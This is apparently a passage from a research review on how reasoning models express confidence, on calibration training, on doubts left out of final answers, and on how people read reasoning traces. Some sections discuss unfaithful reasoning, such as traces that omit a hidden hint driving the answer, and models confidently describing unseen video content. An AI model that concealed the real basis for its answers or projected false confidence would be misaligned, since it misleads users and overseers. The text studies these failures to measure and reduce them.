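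In one trace, Qwen3-14B wrongly names York, rather than Glasgow, as the first British city to be a European City of Culture. The model originally gave its confidence as 85 per cent, both in the trace and after the answer. The probe's score was 0.665, so both numbers were changed to 66. The wrong answer and the words "I'm not 100% sure" were left as they were.

The next table gives results for Qwen3-14B. The last two columns show averages over three other sets of factual questions. Rescaling adjusts the original stated confidence to fit known outcomes on TriviaQA.

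| Source of stated confidence | Calibration error, TriviaQA | Calibration error, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Original model, rescaled | 0.013 | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| Trained on the probe's scores | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Trained on the probe's average score for each question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |

For Ministral-3-8B, training on the probe's scores cut the calibration error on datasets other than TriviaQA from 0.634 to 0.140. Fine-tuning on the same traces without those scores left the error at 0.522, which shows that the scores were responsible for the improvement. Rescaling worked well on TriviaQA but much less well on the other datasets, so the method does more than lower overconfident numbers by a fixed rule.

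The averaged scores work slightly better because the probe mainly separates questions the model can answer from those it can't. Its AUROC for separating right from wrong answers to the same question was only 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B.

Probe distillation changes the final statement and any numbers in the trace, but does not rewrite hedges. The filter might shift the average tone slightly by removing traces that conflict with their new score. Correcting only the final statement can leave a trace that contradicts it. Xi and colleagues compared their method with ConfTuner, which trains only the final number. Among responses that also stated a confidence in the trace, that number differed from the final one by more than 20 points in 28.0 per cent of cases after ConfTuner and 0.1 per cent after probe distillation.

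### A reward for confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, have the model state two numbers, its confidence in the answer (a) and its confidence in the reasoning (r). With z = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = z − (z − a)² − penalty

The first part of the reward, z − (z − a)², comes from an earlier method called RLCR. The penalty is λ₁(a − r)² for a right answer and λ₂r² for a wrong one, where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights set by the researchers. It discourages confident answers with doubtful reasoning, and confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer.

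The reward never checks the reasoning itself, because both numbers depend only on whether the answer is right. It also favours underconfidence. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right and both weights equal some λ. Setting the derivatives of the expected reward to zero gives

a = p / (1 + λp(1 − p)) and r = p · a

With p = 0.5 and λ = 1, the model gets the highest reward by stating 0.4 for the answer and 0.2 for the reasoning. Without the penalty, the best value for a would be 0.5. The value stated for the reasoning is therefore not the model's true estimate of the probability that the reasoning is sound, although lowering stated confidence may be useful in a model that is normally overconfident.

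Lee and Lee trained three models on mathematics problems. The table gives averages for six other datasets, which test factual knowledge and more complex reasoning.

| Model | Training reward | Correct | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correctness only | 47.6% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLCR | 46.0% | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL-ARC | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | Correctness only | 47.2% | 0.48 | 0.55 |
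| Qwen3-8B | RLCR | 51.0% | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | RL-ARC | 51.6% | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Distilled Llama-8B | Correctness only | 40.5% | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Distilled Llama-8B | RLCR | 42.1% | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Distilled Llama-8B | RL-ARC | 43.3% | 0.19 | 0.64 |

RL-ARC had a lower calibration error than RLCR for all three models, with no loss of accuracy. But AUROC, which measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, improved for only one of them. This suggests that much of the improvement in calibration came from the models stating lower confidence overall.

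RL-ARC trains two stated numbers, and its reward doesn't depend on how sure the sentences of the trace sound. None of these three training methods uses a reward that compares the decisiveness of a step with internal confidence at that step. Calculating such a reward with prefix-conditioned resampling would take a lot of compute. The reward could also make models less accurate if it discouraged useful checks, since penalising hesitation words lowered accuracy in experiments by Kim and colleagues.

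### Whether models learn the estimator's errors

A model trained to match one estimate of its confidence will also learn that estimate's errors. Because DeepConf, RCC and sampling consistency give conflicting estimates for the same traces, training that brings stated confidence closer to one may not bring it closer to the others. Liu and colleagues used sampling consistency both to train their models with metacognitive feedback and to evaluate them, so their scores don't show whether the stated confidence also matches token probabilities.

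Xi and colleagues found that errors in the training signal passed to the model. They trained one version of Qwen3-14B on how often each answer appeared among its samples instead of on the probe's scores. On 13.4 per cent of questions, this frequency was far below the probe's average score and underestimated accuracy by 0.38, and the trained model made the same error. The probe also missed some mistakes. When the original model gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question with the options in four different orders, the probe's average score was still 0.67, and the model trained on the probe's scores didn't detect these mistakes either.

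The most accurate training signal isn't always the best one to learn from. On MMLU, the share of correct answers among a model's samples estimated its accuracy on each training question with a typical error of 0.066, compared with 0.255 for the hidden-state probe. Yet on new questions, the model trained on those shares had a calibration error of 0.109, compared with 0.023 for the model trained on the probe's scores. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can learn the probe's ranking because it comes from hidden states, while the sampled shares include variation that the model can only memorise. This is a good reason not to choose a training signal by accuracy alone, but the model still inherits the signal's errors.

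Another reply applies only when the aim is faithfulness. In that case, a falsehood that the model confidently repeats counts as what Yona and colleagues call an honest mistake. This reply defends training towards sampling consistency, but not probe distillation or RL-ARC, which both aim at correctness.

### Whether training changes the signal itself

The second objection is that training may alter the internal confidence that the model is supposed to express. Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.9 in an answer that it gives in only half of its samples. Training can close the gap by lowering the stated confidence to 0.5 or by making the model give that answer in 90 per cent of samples. Both changes produce the same faithfulness score, but if the answer is wrong, the second makes the model repeat the error more often without making its stated confidence more informative.

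Internal confidence seems to have changed in the experiments with metacognitive feedback. Liu and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B's Brier score, which here compares internal rather than stated confidence with correctness, improved from 0.31 to 0.19, while accuracy rose only from 55 to 57 per cent. The small gain in accuracy is unlikely to explain the better Brier score, so the model's consistency probably also changed for the better. Even a prompt can shift an internal measure. With the combined prompt, DeepSeek-R1-8B's average DeepConf score on AIME fell from 0.909 to 0.855.

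The training methods have partial safeguards. With metacognitive feedback, the researchers estimate consistency from the current model, so the target changes as the model does, and the reward for correctness discourages the model from settling on wrong answers. In probe distillation, the probe is frozen and only labels the data, so training doesn't reward the model for changing its hidden states to get a better score from the probe.

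But the probe's scores describe the hidden states of the original reasoning model, and the researchers then train a different checkpoint to state them. Good calibration on new questions makes the trained model's stated confidence useful, but doesn't show that it matches the model's own internal state. Researchers could check this by fitting a new probe to the trained model. For all three training methods, they could also measure DeepConf and sampling consistency on the same questions before and after training, to see whether stated confidence follows a measure that wasn't used in training.

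## Doubt that the answer leaves out, and how readers judge confident reasoning

Someone who reads only a model's final answer won't see the doubts in its trace unless the answer repeats them. Two studies have compared traces with answers, and in both, doubtful material from the trace often ended up in the answer.

### From the trace to the answer

Xu (2026), in *Can You Trust What I Think?*, traced single facts from the reasoning trace to the finished text. Five distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, wrote biographies. Xu discarded trace sentences that only planned the text and had a language model label the rest by their wording as high certainty, low certainty or speculation. Xu then split the traces and biographies into single facts, checked each fact against Wikipedia, and had a judge model match the facts in each biography to the trace sentences that supported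 them. If a model writes "maybe she won the prize in 1962, or was that her brother?" in its trace and then writes in the biography that she won it in 1962, the method links that fact to speculation.

The models included high-certainty facts most often, but doubtful ones only slightly less often. High-certainty facts were also more likely to be correct, though only in models with at least 8 billion parameters. Xu calls these results preliminary and gives no figures, so the size of the differences is unknown. Xu also labelled the certainty of the traces but not of the biographies, so the results show that doubtful facts reach the answer but not whether the answer drops the doubt. The study counts a biography that says its subject "may have won" a prize in the same way as one that says she won it.

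In *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) looked directly for doubts that models leave out of their answers. They tested 16 vision-language models on pairs of simulated videos. One video in each pair shows how a physical event ends. The other doesn't, for example because a wall hides the outcome or the video stops before tumbling dice come to rest, so the model should say that it can't tell. They also tested the models on complete videos with unanswerable questions, such as "What is the weight of the red color?"

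These videos suit the purpose better than biographies because reasoning cannot supply what a video doesn't show, so the answer should still express any doubt about missing evidence. With a biography, a model that doubts a date may recall something later in the trace that reasonably settles it.

The researchers sampled about 100 failures per model, all of them definite answers to unanswerable questions. Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether each trace expressed a doubt that the answer left out, and found such a doubt in 24 per cent of the failures for Qwen3-VL Think and 20 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two of the researchers labelled 100 failures without seeing Claude's labels. On this question they agreed with each other in 92 per cent of cases, and Claude agreed with them in 89 per cent.

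Pramono and colleagues describe these figures in their discussion as shares of all traces, but they are shares of failures. Qwen3-VL Think gave a definite answer to roughly 70 per cent of the unanswerable questions, so about one in six of its traces for such questions contained a doubt that the answer left out.

In most failures, the reasoning expressed no doubt for the answer to repeat. In 87 to 99 per cent of failures, depending on the model, the response described something the video didn't show. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had to say whether a hidden object reached a wall, it described the object entering at 1.0 seconds, hitting the wall at 3.2 seconds and bouncing back. A reader would probably take the exact times as a sign of careful observation.

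The researchers also compared models that write a trace with versions that don't. The table shows how often each model correctly declined to answer.

| Why the question has no answer | Gemini 2.5 Flash, without → with a trace | Qwen3-VL, without → with a trace |
|---|---|---|
| The video hides the outcome | 4.9% → 15.1% | 14.1% → 12.0% |
| The question asks for details no video could show | 11.6% → 16.6% | 33.8% → 19.9% |
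| The video stops too early | 20.4% → 24.5% | 12.9% → 12.1% |
| The question has a false premise | 57.3% → 69.9% | 82.3% → 71.7% |

Pramono and colleagues conclude that Gemini turns some of its doubt into better answers, while Qwen overrides its doubt. The table shows that reasoning helped Gemini and hurt Qwen, but the doubt rates add little support for this explanation. The rates, 24 and 20 per cent, are statistically indistinguishable with samples of about 100. The samples also exclude every case in which a model expressed doubt and then declined to answer. Researchers would have to compare how often doubt appears before definite answers and before refusals to find out what it leads to.

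The prompt made a bigger difference than reasoning did. When the models were told to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, Qwen3-VL Think's rate of correctly declining rose from 29 to 74 per cent. The share of answerable questions it wrongly declined also rose, but only from 1.4 to 5.5 per cent. So these models often leave out doubts that they would express if prompted to.

An experiment on hidden states supports this for a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The researchers calculated the average difference between the model's hidden states for unanswerable and answerable videos, then added it while the model answered questions about other, answerable videos. With the ordinary prompt, the model then declined only 1 per cent of these questions. With the prompt that allowed "I don't know", adding the difference raised the rate from 11 to 54 per cent. This is stronger evidence than a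 successful probe, because changing the hidden states changed the answers. But the difference may represent a readiness to decline rather than uncertainty about the video. The effect of the prompt also varied between model families. In LLaVA-NeXT-Video, the intervention worked about equally well with both prompts.

### How people judge an explanation

Even when an answer expresses the right amount of doubt, readers still have to interpret it correctly. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation, but not its token probabilities. The table gives AUROCs for separating right from wrong answers when the models wrote their explanations in their usual style.

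| Model and type of question | Model's token probabilities | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o-mini, short answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The choice of questions may explain some of the overestimate. The researchers spread the questions evenly over the models' confidence levels, which lowered accuracy to between 50 and 63 per cent, and people used to easier questions might reasonably have expected higher accuracy. The choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

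In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of their token probabilities, and readers' estimates rose with each level. Longer explanations also raised the estimates, but they didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations, with medians of 64 to 115 words, and 0.57 for a single sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

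Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording happened to fit the model's token probabilities. Among these, readers' estimates were closer to the model's accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence that faithful hedges can help readers decide when to trust an answer, although the analysis selected from existing ratings and did not test a system that adjusts its wording. Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and their answers did not become more accurate. Most lacked specialist knowledge, so they could learn from a hedge that an answer was doubtful but not which answer was better.

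The models in that study wrote their explanations after choosing an answer, so the explanations are not reasoning traces. The explanations also usually began with the expression of confidence. A trace of several thousand words may contain dozens of hedges in different places, and the reader has to decide which of them still apply at the end.

Experiments that showed people longer reasoning also suggest that reasoning is persuasive. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared groups of people who saw different kinds of explanation and could not check the answers. Reasoning traces and explanations written afterwards both made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong.

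Devic and colleagues found that reasoning models write longer traces when they are less likely to be right. If length makes a trace more convincing, as it did with the shorter explanations, readers will tend to trust the model more on questions it is more likely to get wrong.

Readers do sometimes notice how good the reasoning is. *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study of fact-checking, found that people responded more to how reliable the displayed reasoning was than to how the interface presented it. The task may explain the difference, since people can sometimes check a factual claim against what they already know. Participants said they used the reasoning mainly to check the model's output and decide how far to trust it, and they wanted it presented in steps with indicators of certainty. Such indicators would have to use a signal other than the wording of the trace,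 such as agreement between repeated answers, because a summary of the wording would be no more reliable than the wording itself.

Displayed reasoning can also discourage people from using what they know. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), 752 participants played hiring managers who screened applicants with the help of a language model. They saw none of the model's reasoning, a brief version or an extensive one. Seeing the reasoning raised trust but led people to use less of the knowledge that the model lacked. *Explaining Too Much?* (2026) suggests that interfaces should ask users for their own reasoning first, because traces alone are unlikely to calibrate users' judgements well.

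Xu found a similar problem when models judged their own factual claims. The models could often tell whether a claim was true when they saw it alone, but were more easily misled when they also saw the whole trace. A small classifier that Xu trained to judge the claims did best when it saw each claim with only the trace sentences that supported it. So a trace can contain useful evidence about a claim and still mislead a model that reads all of it.

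### The right tone and the real reasons

Readers may also take a trace as an explanation of why the model gave its answer. These reasons can be wrong even when the trace expresses the model's confidence faithfully. Suppose a chemistry question includes a note that a professor favours option B. The model chooses B because of the note, but its trace mentions only chemistry and concludes "probably B". If the model chooses B in 70 per cent of samples, and readers take "probably" to mean 70 per cent, they learn the model's confidence correctly but are misled about why it chose B.

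The reverse can also happen, when a trace gives faithful reasons in a tone that doesn't reflect the model's confidence. For example, the trace may contain the calculation that produced the answer but add "I'm not sure about this", even though the model gets the same result every time.

Repeated sampling can reveal the mistaken tone in the second case but not the missing reason in the first. To find that reason, researchers would have to delete the professor's note and see whether the answer changes. Training a model to hedge more faithfully would not make it mention the note.

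The two properties could still be related in practice. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, tested whether models are less certain of answers that depend on something other than the reasons given for them. They used five ordinary instruction-following models on two mathematics datasets and one set of factual questions that require several steps. For each response, DeepSeek V4 Pro identified the earlier steps that the answer logically needs. The researchers then compared the model's token probabilities for the answer when it saw all the steps, only the needed ones, or none:

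D₁ = KL[ p(answer with all steps) ‖ p(answer with needed steps) ]

D₂ = KL[ p(answer with needed steps) ‖ p(answer with no steps) ]

unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

The model's input includes the question in all three cases, and the researchers add up the divergences over the tokens of the answer. Suppose a model gives the answer 36 a probability of 0.9 after the whole trace, 0.8 after only the needed steps and 0.1 after the question alone. With all other answers grouped as one alternative, D₁ is 0.037 and D₂ is 1.363, so the unfaithfulness is 2.6 per cent.

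To check the measure, the researchers privately told the model that an expert agreed with its original answer and told it not to mention this. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the average unfaithfulness of the answer rose from 3.1 to 5.0 per cent on one mathematics dataset and from 2.9 to 6.2 per cent on the other. The measure therefore detects at least some hidden influence.

Less faithful answers were also less certain. Across models and datasets, the rank correlation between an answer's unfaithfulness score and the entropy of its token probabilities ranged from 0.330 to 0.796. The unfaithfulness score for the whole trace had no clear relationship with the answer's entropy. Neither score was consistently related to whether the answer was right.

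The score can rise because of a doubt that any reader of the trace can see, so a higher score doesn't mean that an uncertain answer has a hidden cause. In the example, suppose the trace also contains the paragraph "But if order matters, it would be 72", and this lowers the final probability of 36 from 0.9 to 0.6. The answer doesn't logically need that paragraph, so its effect counts as unfaithful, and the score rises from 2.6 to 7.1 per cent. By this measure, a model whose written doubts lower its certainty can look less faithful than one whose written doubts have no effect.

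Some of the correlation may also come from the measure itself. When the needed steps already make an answer almost certain, the other steps usually change its probability very little, so both D₁ and the entropy are low. Entropy also measures the model's internal confidence rather than its wording, so the study doesn't show whether traces with unfaithful reasons sound less sure. If a model's wording doesn't match its internal confidence, readers can't use a hesitant tone to identify unfaithful reasons.

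### What a reader can infer from a trace

A hesitant trace is a reason to check the answer, because hesitation is more common on questions that models get wrong. But it is not good evidence that the model would answer differently next time. The model's answer may already be fixed, or the same doubt may appear in every attempt, as possibly happened with QwQ-32B in the LegalBench example.

If the answer sounds more confident than the trace, the reader can check whether the trace resolved the doubt. Suppose a model writes "maybe I've counted some pairs twice" in its trace, then lists all the pairs and again gets 36. A firm answer of 36 is reasonable. If the trace goes straight from the doubt to the answer, the doubt still applies. A reader could have found such a doubt in about a quarter of the sampled Qwen3-VL Think failures, while the remaining traces contained no warning.

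Readers can conclude less from a confident trace than its tone suggests. Yona and colleagues propose that "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. Readers can't yet interpret traces this way, because wording and sampling consistency were only weakly related in the Yale study. They can instead ask the question several times in separate conversations. Different answers would show that the confident tone was misleading, but a model that gives the same answer each time could still be wrong.

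A confident tone also doesn't show that the stated reasons produced the answer. A reader can still check whether those reasons support it. If every step of a proof is valid, the conclusion follows, however the model reached it. That check is harder for a medical recommendation or an assessment of a job applicant, where the trace may give plausible reasons and omit the one that decided the outcome. Changing the suspected factor and asking again might reveal the omission, but reading the trace more carefully won't.
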